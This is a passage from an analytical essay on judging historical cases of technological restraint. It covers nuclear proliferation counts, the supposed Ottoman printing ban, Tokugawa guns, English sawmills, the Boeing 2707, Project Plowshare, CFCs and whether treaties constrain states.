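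Bleek's (2017) numbers in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* fit the lower end of this range. At least 31 countries explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one (16 according to another published summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, one fewer than Bleek's ten because South Africa dismantled its arsenal.

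Maas is right that most of these states never acquired a weapon (21 of the 31, or 68%). But of the 17 that launched a programme, ten succeeded, or 59%. Most of the states that stopped did so while they were still exploring the idea. A forecaster who wants to know whether states stop after committing themselves should therefore use only the 17 that launched a programme.

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which builds on Bleek's work, sets a low threshold for classifying a country as considering nuclear weapons. Its leaders need only have explored whether acquiring them was possible and desirable. To be classified as pursuing them, a country must have an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. The dataset excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine from the countries that possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational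 control of the ones the Soviet Union left behind. Including those three would increase the number of states counted as having given up nuclear weapons.

Experts also disagree about particular countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* says Argentina and Brazil considered nuclear weapons and abandoned their programmes. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) lists Argentina as a case from 1968 to 1990, but concludes that it was seeking technological autonomy and its own energy supply rather than a bomb. In 1973 Argentina chose a Canadian reactor over a German offer that included the latest enrichment technology. Its secret enrichment plant, discovered in 1983, was working towards uranium enriched to 20%, while weapons need about 90%.

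If Monteiro and Debs are right, Argentina never wanted a nuclear weapon, so it did not give one up. Removing two such countries from a list of 31 would lower the share that never acquired weapons only from 68% to 66%, so the count is fairly robust. The case studies are less robust, because anyone who draws lessons from how Argentina was persuaded to stop may be explaining something that did not happen. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in the review *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also warns that it is uncertain how accurate and complete the data on started and abandoned programmes are.

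Giving up a programme also doesn't show that a state rejected the weapon for good. Mattiacci and Jones found that states with more capacity to build a bomb, known as nuclear latency, were more likely to pursue one but also more likely to reverse course, since they could restart easily. About two dozen countries keep some of this capacity as a hedge, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Some of the 21 may have decided that being able to build the bomb was enough.

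### Programmes that never began

Even a complete list of nuclear programmes would leave out the states that threats had deterred from starting one. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that American sanctions look ineffective because the many programmes they prevented never began.

In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, so leaders considering a nuclear programme had to weigh the likely penalty before they began. States that relied heavily on the United States for trade and protection had the most to lose and tended not to start. The states that went ahead were insulated, inward-looking regimes that could withstand sanctions. The United States therefore imposed sanctions mainly on the governments least likely to give in, and the sanctions failed in most of the visible cases.

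Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 states would start a programme if the United States did not threaten sanctions. Fifteen of them depend on the United States, and the threat deters them from starting. The other five start and face sanctions, and one of them then stops. A historian who studies only the sanctions that were imposed would find a success rate of one in five, or 20%, even though the policy prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes, or 80%.

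Miller tested the argument with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The overall trend fits the argument. Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him. But this decline could have other causes, such as a loss of interest in the bomb or the wider system of non-proliferation treaties, which Mattiacci and Jones also found to deter new programmes.

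*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's 2014 doctoral thesis, offers more persuasive evidence. It finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policy began. A general loss of interest would not obviously affect those states more than others. The comparison is imperfect, because dependent states often have American protection and so have less need for a bomb of their own. South Korea and Taiwan help address this problem, since both faced serious threats and had already started programmes when American pressure led them to stop. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if a dependent state had underestimated the risk of facing them.

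Hidden deterrence is a tempting argument because it lets people count any absence of cases as a success. Miller's version is better than most because it predicts which states should be missing from the cases. We can apply the same test to other claims. If someone claims that the threat of prison has stopped scientists from cloning people, we can check whether attempts are rarer in countries that would prosecute them than in those that would not. If there is no difference, perhaps few scientists wanted to try.

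It is also debatable which government is responsible for this restraint. A government that forgoes nuclear weapons to protect its trade is avoiding a penalty, and may have no objection to the weapons themselves. But the penalty exists because another government thought their spread dangerous. These cases are the hardest to list, but they are some of the most relevant to whether outside pressure can hold back a technology.

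### Estimating how many cases are missing

When two people compile lists of cases separately, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. This method is called *capture-recapture*. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

**estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both**

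Suppose one collector finds 20 stalled technologies, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first collector found a third of the second collector's cases. If the first collector also found a third of all cases, then 20 is a third of the total, which is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two lists name 30 different technologies, so about 30 are on neither list. Because the overlap is small, one shared case more or less changes the estimate considerably. Four shared cases would give a total of 75, and six would give 50.

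The calculation assumes that every case is equally easy to find and that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Neither assumption is true of stalled technologies. Some are famous, so both collectors find them, and the large overlap makes it seem that the collectors have found most of the cases that exist.

For example, suppose there are really 130 stalled technologies, of which 10 are famous and 120 are obscure:

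| | Real number | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Obscure | 120 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 130 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The lists are the same size as before and have the same overlap, so the formula still gives 60, less than half the true number. Applying the formula separately to each row gives the right answer, 10 famous cases and 120 obscure ones. In practice, it is hard to sort cases by fame in advance, and an estimate that depends on a single shared obscure case would be very unreliable.

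The formula can badly underestimate the total when applied to real collections. Grace's ten entries and Harrison's six have four subjects in common, including nuclear weapons and geoengineering, so the formula gives 10 × 6 / 4, or 15 cases in all. Yet if only one in five of Maas's roughly 160 candidates were a case of restraint, there would be 32 in his collection alone. Grace and Harrison probably overlap so much because both looked for prominent technologies, and those four are among the first that come to mind.

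Collectors who borrow examples from one another also make the estimate too low. If they search in different places, the estimate can be too high. A historian of weapons and a historian of medicine might share no cases at all, and then the formula gives no finite answer. Collectors who use different definitions will also share too few cases, so they need to agree on what counts as restraint before comparing lists.

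If the two collectors found the same cases mainly because those cases are famous, the estimate is best treated as a minimum for the number of stalls that collectors could have found. It leaves out the states that Miller thinks sanctions deterred, because they never started a programme that either collector could discover. A base rate would also require the same estimate for technologies that went ahead, including those where the only objection came from an employee nobody listened to.

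## Checking whether the famous cases happened as told

Adding cases to a list does not help if the ones already on it never happened. Someone compiling a dozen examples usually gives each a sentence or two and takes some from earlier lists or popular books. Checking one properly can take weeks in archives, often in another language. When a story is copied from list to list, each repetition looks like another source, even if all of them go back to one writer.

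Stories also last because people with opposite aims find them useful. Enomoto (2018) describes in *Giving Up the Gun?* how American supporters of gun control cite Japan's supposed surrender of firearms as a success, while their opponents reply that only a dictatorship could have managed it. Neither side has much reason to ask whether it happened. Writers on AI also use such cases for opposite purposes. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists a Japanese firearms ban as a case of restraint, while Suleyman cites Ottoman printing and Japan's isolation to show that containment fails in the end.

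### The Ottoman ban on printing

In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the Ottoman Empire had no press until 1727. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* still presents the first decree as fact.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for the decrees that had supposedly banned printing in the Ottoman Empire. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), she concluded that the ban was a rumour that began in Europe. The historian Ann Blair retraced the argument in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). Scholars had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found only two decrees about printing, and neither banned it. The first, from 1588, protected two Italian merchants who were importing books printed in Arabic. The second, from 1727, allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika,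 a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

A French book by André Thevet, published in 1584, contains the earliest known claim of a ban, about a century after the first supposed decree. Thevet knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. He wrote that the sultans forbade people to *use* printed books, on pain of death. Later writers changed this to a ban on printing and dated it to 1483, 1484 or 1485. Luigi Marsigli, who spoke the language and had been a prisoner of war among Ottoman soldiers, denied that any prohibition existed. He thought the Turks were protecting the livelihoods of their copyists, of whom he counted 90,000 in Constantinople.

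Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post later updated to discuss Schwartz's article, argues that there was still a ban in practice. He reasonably asks how many decrees survive from that period. He also quotes a sixteenth-century traveller who reported that Jewish printers in the empire could not print in Turkish or Arabic, which is evidence of a restriction, though perhaps only on non-Muslims. But Pearse also infers from the absence of Muslim printing before 1727 that the authorities did not allow it. This does not follow, because Muslims may not have wanted to print.

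Events after 1727 suggest that permission was not the main obstacle. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. This test is imperfect because the permit excluded religious books, which might have sold best. Religious scholars also did not simply oppose the press. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they checked Müteferrika's proofs and later helped to revive his press, though this is weak evidence of attitudes in the 1480s.

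The claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing is unsupported. Muslims in the empire started printing late, for reasons that historians still dispute, but the claim that the empire had no press before 1727 is false. Sabev (2025) notes in *The Müteferrika Press* that Hebrew presses were operating there in the late fifteenth century and that Armenian and Greek presses followed.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

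Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese mastered firearms and then abandoned them for more than 200 years after 1637. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, supposedly returned the country to swords. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s, and Enomoto summarises their evidence in English. The best-known disarmament order, the Sword Hunt of 1588, came before the Tokugawa took power. Its text mentioned guns, but in practice it mainly stopped villagers from wearing swords, a mark of the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer off their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers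 had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

The aftermath of the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, is especially hard to reconcile with Perrin's account. A local lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, and in 1639 his successor gave them back.

The Japanese did largely stop shooting each other. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also kept to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. The shoguns controlled gunmaking too, and production fell steeply, although the end of a century of civil war would have reduced demand anyway.

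Perrin exaggerates how far Japan gave up guns. The surviving village records come from particular domains and can't give a national total, but they refute the claim that Japan was almost free of guns. Japan is a better example of controlling how people used a weapon than of giving one up. Suleyman's version does not depend on Perrin's, because it is about Japan's isolation from foreigners.

### English sawmills and the law that never existed

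Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog attributes a delay of centuries in English sawmilling to a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed sawmills. Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, confirms that the belief existed, having found it in a builder's dictionary of 1734 and, in very similar words, in reference works of 1743, 1754 and 1819–20. Cooney searched the parliamentary records and found no such Act. The origin of the error is uncertain. Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, quotes the passage from a 1726 dictionary by Richard Neve, but Cooney reported finding nothing on the subject in that dictionary.

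One contemporary, Robert Dossie, wrote in 1768 that the belief was "perhaps, the principal cause" of England's having so few sawmills. But Dossie was writing for the Society of Arts, which was promoting sawmills, and he gave two other reasons, that hand sawyers opposed the mills and that merchants would keep importing ready-sawn boards as long as they were cheaper.

Bowett found that in the 1750s importing a sawn oak board did cost less than importing a log and paying English sawyers to cut it. But this comparison uses the price of sawing by hand. Sawing by mill would have been cheaper, so the figures do not show that a mill would have lost money.

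The events after the error was corrected are more informative. In 1767, with the Society's encouragement, a timber merchant named Charles Dingley built a large wind-powered sawmill at Limehouse in London. A mob led by sawyers damaged it the next year. Parliament then awarded Dingley £2,000 and made damaging a sawmill a felony, which should have removed any doubt about the law. If the mistaken belief had been the main obstacle, mills should then have spread quickly.

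Cooney found little sign of this before the 1820s. The Limehouse mill itself had stood unused for many years by 1795, according to Cooney's 1998 follow-up, also called *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*. Cooney put more weight on the scarcity of English timber and on competition from the Dutch, who had hundreds of mills. He allowed, though, that fear of the sawyers could have deterred investors if expected profits were modest. Bowett is more optimistic about the mills after 1769, pointing out that imports shifted from boards to logs, which must have been sawn in England.

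The story is exaggerated. People held the belief, and it may have discouraged some investors. But written records of it begin in the 1720s or 1730s, so it can't explain why England lacked sawmills in the two centuries before. The only state prohibition Cooney found was an order by Charles I in 1635 against a single wind-powered mill.

### Early electric cars

Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that electric cars had as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because petrol cars came to seem more masculine and suited people who wanted to go touring. A commenter on a version of the essay found this explanation deeply implausible and thought it more likely that batteries could not match petrol engines until very recently, citing a roughly fivefold rise in battery energy density between 1990 and 2020.

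Another commenter replied that the two explanations are hard to separate. People saw electric cars as feminine partly because of technical features, since the cars made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand. The touring that Maas describes also depends on range.

Neither commenter offered evidence about the cars buyers were choosing between at the time. Battery improvements since 1990 show that old batteries were poor, but batteries were just as poor when electric cars were selling well. The battery explanation works only if something else changed. Petrol cars may have improved faster, for example, or drivers may have begun to travel further.

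A useful test would be to look at companies that bought delivery vans, since they presumably cared less than private motorists about seeming masculine. If they gave up electric vehicles at the same time as private motorists, and on the same kinds of route, that would support the technical explanation. Without such evidence the cause is disputed, and the case should not count as an example of a viable technology failing for cultural reasons.

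### How deeply compilers study modern cases

Schwartz's article on one supposed ban runs to almost 17,000 words, while Harrison based each estimate of the influence of protest on two to four hours of reading. The range was 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to abandon nuclear weapons. Harrison asked specialists for corrections, but the ranges are quick personal judgements, and quoting them without saying so makes them look like measurements.

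Harrison dates the Swedish and Saami groups' letter against SCoPEx to February 2022, but also writes that about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold until 2022. The letter must therefore have been sent in February 2021. The error doesn't affect Harrison's conclusion, which depends on the one-month gap.

The organisers of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment, postponed it on 26 September 2011. Campaigners published their open letter opposing it later that day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement. The organisers may have expected such opposition, as Harrison notes, but they were also dealing with a conflict of interest over a patent application.

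A reader found a more serious problem in how Harrison measured influence. The original measure was 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without protests. This treats the restraint as certain once people protested, just because it happened. By the same reasoning, someone who shouts at a die before it lands on six has raised the chance of a six by 83 percentage points, from 17% to 100%.

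The correct comparison uses two separate estimates:

**influence of protest = probability of restraint with protest − probability of restraint without it**

Suppose a government had a 50% chance of cancelling a project without protests and a 70% chance with them. The protests added 20 percentage points, but the original measure would give 50. The extra 30 points are the chance that the project would have survived the protests. The original measure exaggerates most when the protesters were lucky to succeed, and it can never show that a protest was useless or backfired unless the project was certain to be cancelled without it.

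Harrison accepted the objection and changed the definition. But restraint seems inevitable in hindsight once it has happened, which makes it hard to estimate from such a case how likely restraint is when people protest. A researcher would also need to look at similar protests that failed.

A reader might instead want to know how likely it is that a cancellation that did happen depended on the protests. In the example, if protests never backfire, that probability is 20/70, or about 29%. This question is also sensible, but 29% is not how much we should expect a future protest to raise the probability of cancellation.

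### A checking procedure

For a case that matters to an argument, five checks will catch most of these problems:

1. **Primary source.** Find the law, decree or order. If nobody can produce it, follow the citations back to the earliest claim and ask how that writer could have known. A missing document is stronger evidence where good records survive, as they mostly do for Parliament, than where they don't.
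2. **Specialist historian.** Read someone who works on that place and period in the original language, and look for a specialist who disagrees.
3. **Date.** Check when the restriction began and ended, and whether the supposed cause came before the effect.
4. **Scope.** Establish who could not do what, and where. Harrison explained to one reader that Europe's "moratorium" on modified crops meant a halt to new approvals from 1999 to 2002, which is much narrower than a ban on the crops.
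5. **Evidence of cause.** Find out what happened after the supposed cause disappeared, or in places that never had it. A participant's explanation is useful, but participants may have something to promote.

A case that fails one check may still support a smaller claim. If it does, the compiler should rewrite the entry to make only that claim and reconsider whether it belongs in the collection.

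## Telling restraint from a technology that was failing anyway

A case can pass all of these checks and still be a poor example of restraint, because the technology people opposed may have been about to stop for other reasons. Opposition often grows as a project runs late and over budget, because critics then have more to criticise. Afterwards the opponents tend to get the credit, since a public campaign is more memorable than a disappointing cost estimate.

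A technology may also stall for several reasons at once. Opponents can end a project that was already weak, or one that would have ended a few years later anyway. Anyone compiling case studies therefore has to estimate how long the technology would have lasted, and how far it would have spread, if nobody had objected.

### Four tests

| Test | Points to restraint | Points to a failing technology | How it can mislead |
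|---|---|---|---|
| What did insiders expect before the opposition grew? | They expected it to work and to pay | They already had doubts | Insiders exaggerate to win funding |
| Did rivals without the restriction build it? | They built it and it paid | They lost money or gave up too | Rivals may have had subsidies, or restrictions of their own |
| Did it return when the restriction ended? | Work soon resumed | Nobody took it up again | Skills may have disappeared, or the technology may have improved |
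| Had a better substitute arrived? | No | Yes | The restriction may have prompted the substitute |

The test of expectations matters most if we want to know whether people can refuse something tempting. A company that gives up a product it expects to earn billions has shown restraint, even if the product would have flopped. The other tests rely partly on later events, which help show what the technology was worth but not what anyone believed at the time.

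### The Boeing 2707

The tests mostly support Harrison's decision to leave out this supersonic airliner because of its costs and technical problems, but they also suggest that the opposition mattered.

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in June 1963, when Britain and France were already planning Concorde. Insiders had doubts from the start, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates used in Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Even the manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. Airlines were keener and ordered 122 of the aircraft, according to HistoryLink.

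Boeing won the contract with a swing-wing design, then admitted after another year of work that the machinery to move the wings was too heavy. The design weight rose to 750,000 pounds, from an original target of 350,000. The expected sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, also grew. The first organised opposition, the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, formed only in March 1967, almost four years after Kennedy's announcement.

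But poor prospects alone had not stopped the project. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews. Both were highly unfavourable, and one recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, and Congress approved the money by a wide margin. Within about a year the aircraft had become a national political issue. The House passed the next funding request by only 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it in December 1970 by 52 to 41. According to Gizmodo, the Senate voted against the project again in 1971, by 51 to 46, and two prototypes would have cost at least another $500 million. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper article of 30 March 1971, put the cost so far at $860 million, rising to about $1.1 billion once the government had settled its contracts.

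*The Supersonic Transport* credits public opposition with finally halting the programme. It also reports that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it wanted to spend the money on other priorities, and that expert testimony about the weak economics settled the decision. These explanations are compatible, because the economic case had been weak for eight years and the campaign made Congress pay attention to that weakness.

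Concorde shows roughly what the opponents prevented. Air France and British Airways took seven each and no other airline bought any, although some sold for far below the list price. Concorde used three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The comparison is imperfect because Concorde also faced limits on night flights into New York and on supersonic flight over land, but high fuel costs would have been a problem even without them.

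Supersonic airliners have not yet returned. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST*, NASA tried again with American manufacturers in the 1990s. It ended the programme in 1998 after Boeing concluded that a supersonic airliner would have to be as quiet and economical as the best subsonic one, which was impossible. The American ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force, so this episode doesn't show whether the technology would have failed without it. Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. If a profitable airliner follows, it will show that the ban mattered, but not that the 2707 would have made money in the 1970s, because engines and materials have improved for fifty years.

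The opposition therefore probably ended the American project early, but it is unlikely to have deprived anyone of a profitable aircraft. The same evidence counts against using Concorde as an example of failed resistance. Campaigners in Britain failed to stop it, yet only 14 Concordes carried passengers for an airline.

### Project Plowshare

Plowshare was an American programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering and extracting natural gas. Pell (2023), in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*, counts 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. Its projects ended for different reasons, and treating Plowshare as one case hides those differences.

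An Inupiat community 48 kilometres away, whose members hunted caribou on the land, opposed the planned harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska. Ecologists confirmed that radioactive material could pass from lichen to caribou to people. The government never built the harbour, but never formally cancelled it. Planners estimated that a new canal across Central America might force up to 30,000 people to leave their homes. In 1970 the official study commission advised against any decision that relied on nuclear excavation.

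Project Ketch is the clearest case of restraint. Columbia Gas wanted to use a 24-kiloton explosion to create gas storage under a Pennsylvania forest. Residents collected 4,600 signatures and questioned officials for more than three and a half hours at a public forum in April 1968. The company withdrew its application within three months. It had not yet run a test that could have failed, so disappointing technical results can't explain the decision.

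Gas extraction was the most promising use, and insiders were optimistic about it. A 1967 report suggested that nuclear explosions could add at least 18 years to the national gas supply at a fraction of the usual cost. The first gas test, Gasbuggy, took place that December. Production rose to six to eight times its earlier rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the company never sold any. Tests in 1969 and 1973 also produced no saleable gas.

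The companies had nothing to sell partly because regulators would not allow it for safety reasons, so the lack of sales is a poor guide to whether the project was commercially viable. A better guide is an estimate from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), which runs the former test site. By 1974 the government and its partners had put about $82 million into gas extraction, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15% to 40% of it, or about $12 million to $33 million. The estimate assumes that customers would have bought all the recoverable gas, so it suggests that the project would have lost money even without the safety restriction. However, the $82 million included the cost of experiments, which later wells would not have had to repeat.

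The organisations involved explain the ending differently. Livermore, which led the research, blames environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear technology. The Nevada site also mentions these but adds that the country's energy needs did not justify such elaborate procedures. In 1976 a federal energy official called the method "not commercially attractive" and the public "downright hostile".

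The Soviet programme is a useful comparison because its managers did not have to win over local voters or sell to private customers. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) reports 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. More than half were for two of the programme's 13 applications, one of which was making underground cavities in salt to store gas condensate. This suggests that American opponents may have prevented some workable uses, but it does not show that those uses were profitable, since a state can keep funding something that loses money.

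It is still too early to apply the test of return. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit peaceful nuclear explosions but is not yet in force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. There is also less reason to return to the gas projects, because hydraulic fracturing now extracts gas from similar rock without making the gas radioactive.

### Nuclear-powered aircraft

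Nuclear-powered aircraft are a much weaker example of restraint. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, telling Congress that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. No large public campaign had opposed it. The Soviet Union flew a bomber that carried a reactor but ran on conventional engines, and Soviet designers gave up as well. By then both countries had long-range missiles, which did not need to circle for days within reach of a target.

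Maas gives risk and cost as the two causes, but they are hard to separate for the nuclear-powered bomber. Its crew needed shielding from the reactor, and the weight of that shielding was one of the main engineering problems. A missile has no crew to protect, and in October 2025 Russian officials announced that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. This suggests that some forms of nuclear flight could work, but it doesn't make the crewed bomber a case of restraint.

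### CFCs

CFCs differ from the other three because they already worked and sold well, so they were clearly not failing when scientists warned in 1974 that they might destroy ozone. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs internationally.

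DuPont, the largest producer, at first opposed regulation. By the mid-1980s it saw that global limits could create a more profitable market for substitutes, which it was well placed to make, and it supported the Protocol. The substitute test suggests that the company gave up little. But DuPont needed the limits because customers had little reason to pay for a replacement while CFCs were cheap and legal. Without regulation, CFCs would probably have stayed in use for much longer.

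Later events support this view. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although production was supposed to have ended worldwide. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Evidently, some manufacturers still found the chemical worth making when they thought they wouldn't be caught.

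Phasing out CFCs was a real case of restraint, but it required little sacrifice. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from applying the Protocol alone, by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The case shows that governments can remove a profitable product when the danger is clear and the leading company can sell something else. It is weak evidence that companies will give up a product they can't replace.

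### Treaties that ask for little

The Montreal Protocol is also an example in a wider debate about whether treaties change what governments do. In the early 1990s several scholars of international law found that states generally comply with their treaties, even with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may comply because most treaties require little beyond what those states would have done anyway.

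They compared this to a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. Orchestras in her district have cut rehearsals by 75% but make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it:

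**depth = expected level without the treaty − level the treaty allows**

Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant and would cut this to 60 without a treaty. If a treaty requires a cut to 50 and the country complies, its emissions fall by 50 units, but the treaty accounts for only 10 of them.

Some well-known arms treaties were shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%, so both sides could comply while building thousands more. Later treaties required deep cuts, but Downs and colleagues doubted how much those cuts showed about the treaties' effect, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. They also reported that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

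The CFC cuts made before the Montreal Protocol weaken it as an example of a powerful treaty, but they do not show that CFCs were a failing technology. Some of those cuts resulted from national bans, which were themselves a form of restraint. The treaty may have recorded a decision that several governments had already made.

### Screening and constraining

A treaty *screens* states if they sign only the treaties they already intend to keep, and *constrains* them if signing changes how they behave. Compliance is high in both cases, so high compliance alone doesn't show which is happening.

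Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate constraint from screening using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it agree not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII imposed restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not.

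Most of this gap can't be an effect of signing. Among countries that signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. Von Stein found that, after allowing for economic conditions, countries about to sign behaved much like those that had already signed. The Fund encouraged this pattern by usually asking countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

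Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories impose restrictions, and one for whether non-signatories do. The model allows the unmeasured influences on signing to be related to those on restrictions. She then calculated how likely a typical non-signatory would be to impose restrictions if it had signed and if it had not.

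In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing made new ones 13 percentage points less likely. After that the effect almost disappeared. The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier estimated an effect as high as 27 points. Von Stein calculated that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the standard method, depending on how long ago a country had last imposed restrictions.

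Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, governments that don't expect to keep it are less likely to sign, and those that do sign are less likely to break it. They also argued that governments may change their behaviour before signing because they plan to sign, in which case some of the early improvement is an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing.

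Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's model. When they switched off its correction for hidden selection, the estimated effect in the first two years rose by only about four points. Most of the difference from the earlier result came from other choices, especially how the model dealt with the passage of time.

For their own estimate, they looked at 66 countries over six-year periods, with each country signing in the fifth year. They searched 1,634 other periods for matches with the same number of years with restrictions in the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and 24.2 points in the next. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from −0.7 to 35.6 points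 for the same year and from 3.9 to 43.1 points for the next.

This is decent evidence of constraint, but matching can only make countries alike in ways researchers have measured. Simmons and Hopkins included signs of political will, such as openness to foreign investment and membership of the world trade system. Governments' private intentions could still differ, which was von Stein's original concern. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but both sides agree that countries do not sign at random, so simply comparing signatories with other countries would be misleading.

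The same problem affects Scharre and Lamberth's record of weapons bans, since states give up little by banning weapons that were never very effective. To show that a ban constrained anyone, we need a state that wanted the weapon, signed the ban, and then complied when it had a reason not to.

### The opposite mistake

All of this could encourage a sceptic to dismiss every case, which is the misreading that Maas warned about in Verfassungsblog. If abandoning a technology is taken as proof that it was unworkable, no case can count as restraint.

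Restraint is easy to mistake for failure partly because opposition can raise a technology's costs. Lawsuits from conservation groups helped delay Plowshare's 1969 gas test, which cost the company involved nearly double the original estimate. The published figures do not show how much of the increase came from the delays. A historian who saw only the final accounts might blame the whole overrun on poor engineering.

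Stopping a technology early also prevents people from learning how to improve it. The first version of almost any technology is expensive, so a project that ends after three experiments will look worse than one that continues for thirty years. Plowshare's poor returns may partly reflect this, although more practice might not have solved the problem of radioactive gas.

Someone compiling cases can limit both mistakes by recording mixed cases separately. Suppose a collection has 30 stalls (the numbers are invented), of which 10 are clearly restraint, 8 are clearly failing technologies and 12 are mixed. The restraint share is 33% if every mixed case counts as a failure and 73% if they all count as restraint. The range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than choosing whichever end suits the argument. More research can narrow it, for example into what the engineers and investors in the mixed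 cases expected before anyone objected.

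## Estimating how much value was given up, and by whom

A clear case of restraint is still weak evidence if the people who held back had little to gain from going ahead. DuPont gave up CFCs at little cost because it could sell the substitutes. Even when a technology's benefits are enormous, the people who hold back can give up little if most of those benefits would have gone to others who had no say in whether anyone built it.

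### What the builder could keep

The *capturable value* of a technology is the part of its benefit that its builder could keep. For a company, this is profit. For a government, it is the benefit to its own country. Suppose a vaccine would prevent $100 billion of illness and earn its maker $1 billion. A company that decides not to make it has resisted a $1 billion temptation, regardless of how much everyone else loses.

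Innovators usually keep only a small share of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy a product and push its price down, so customers get most of the gain.

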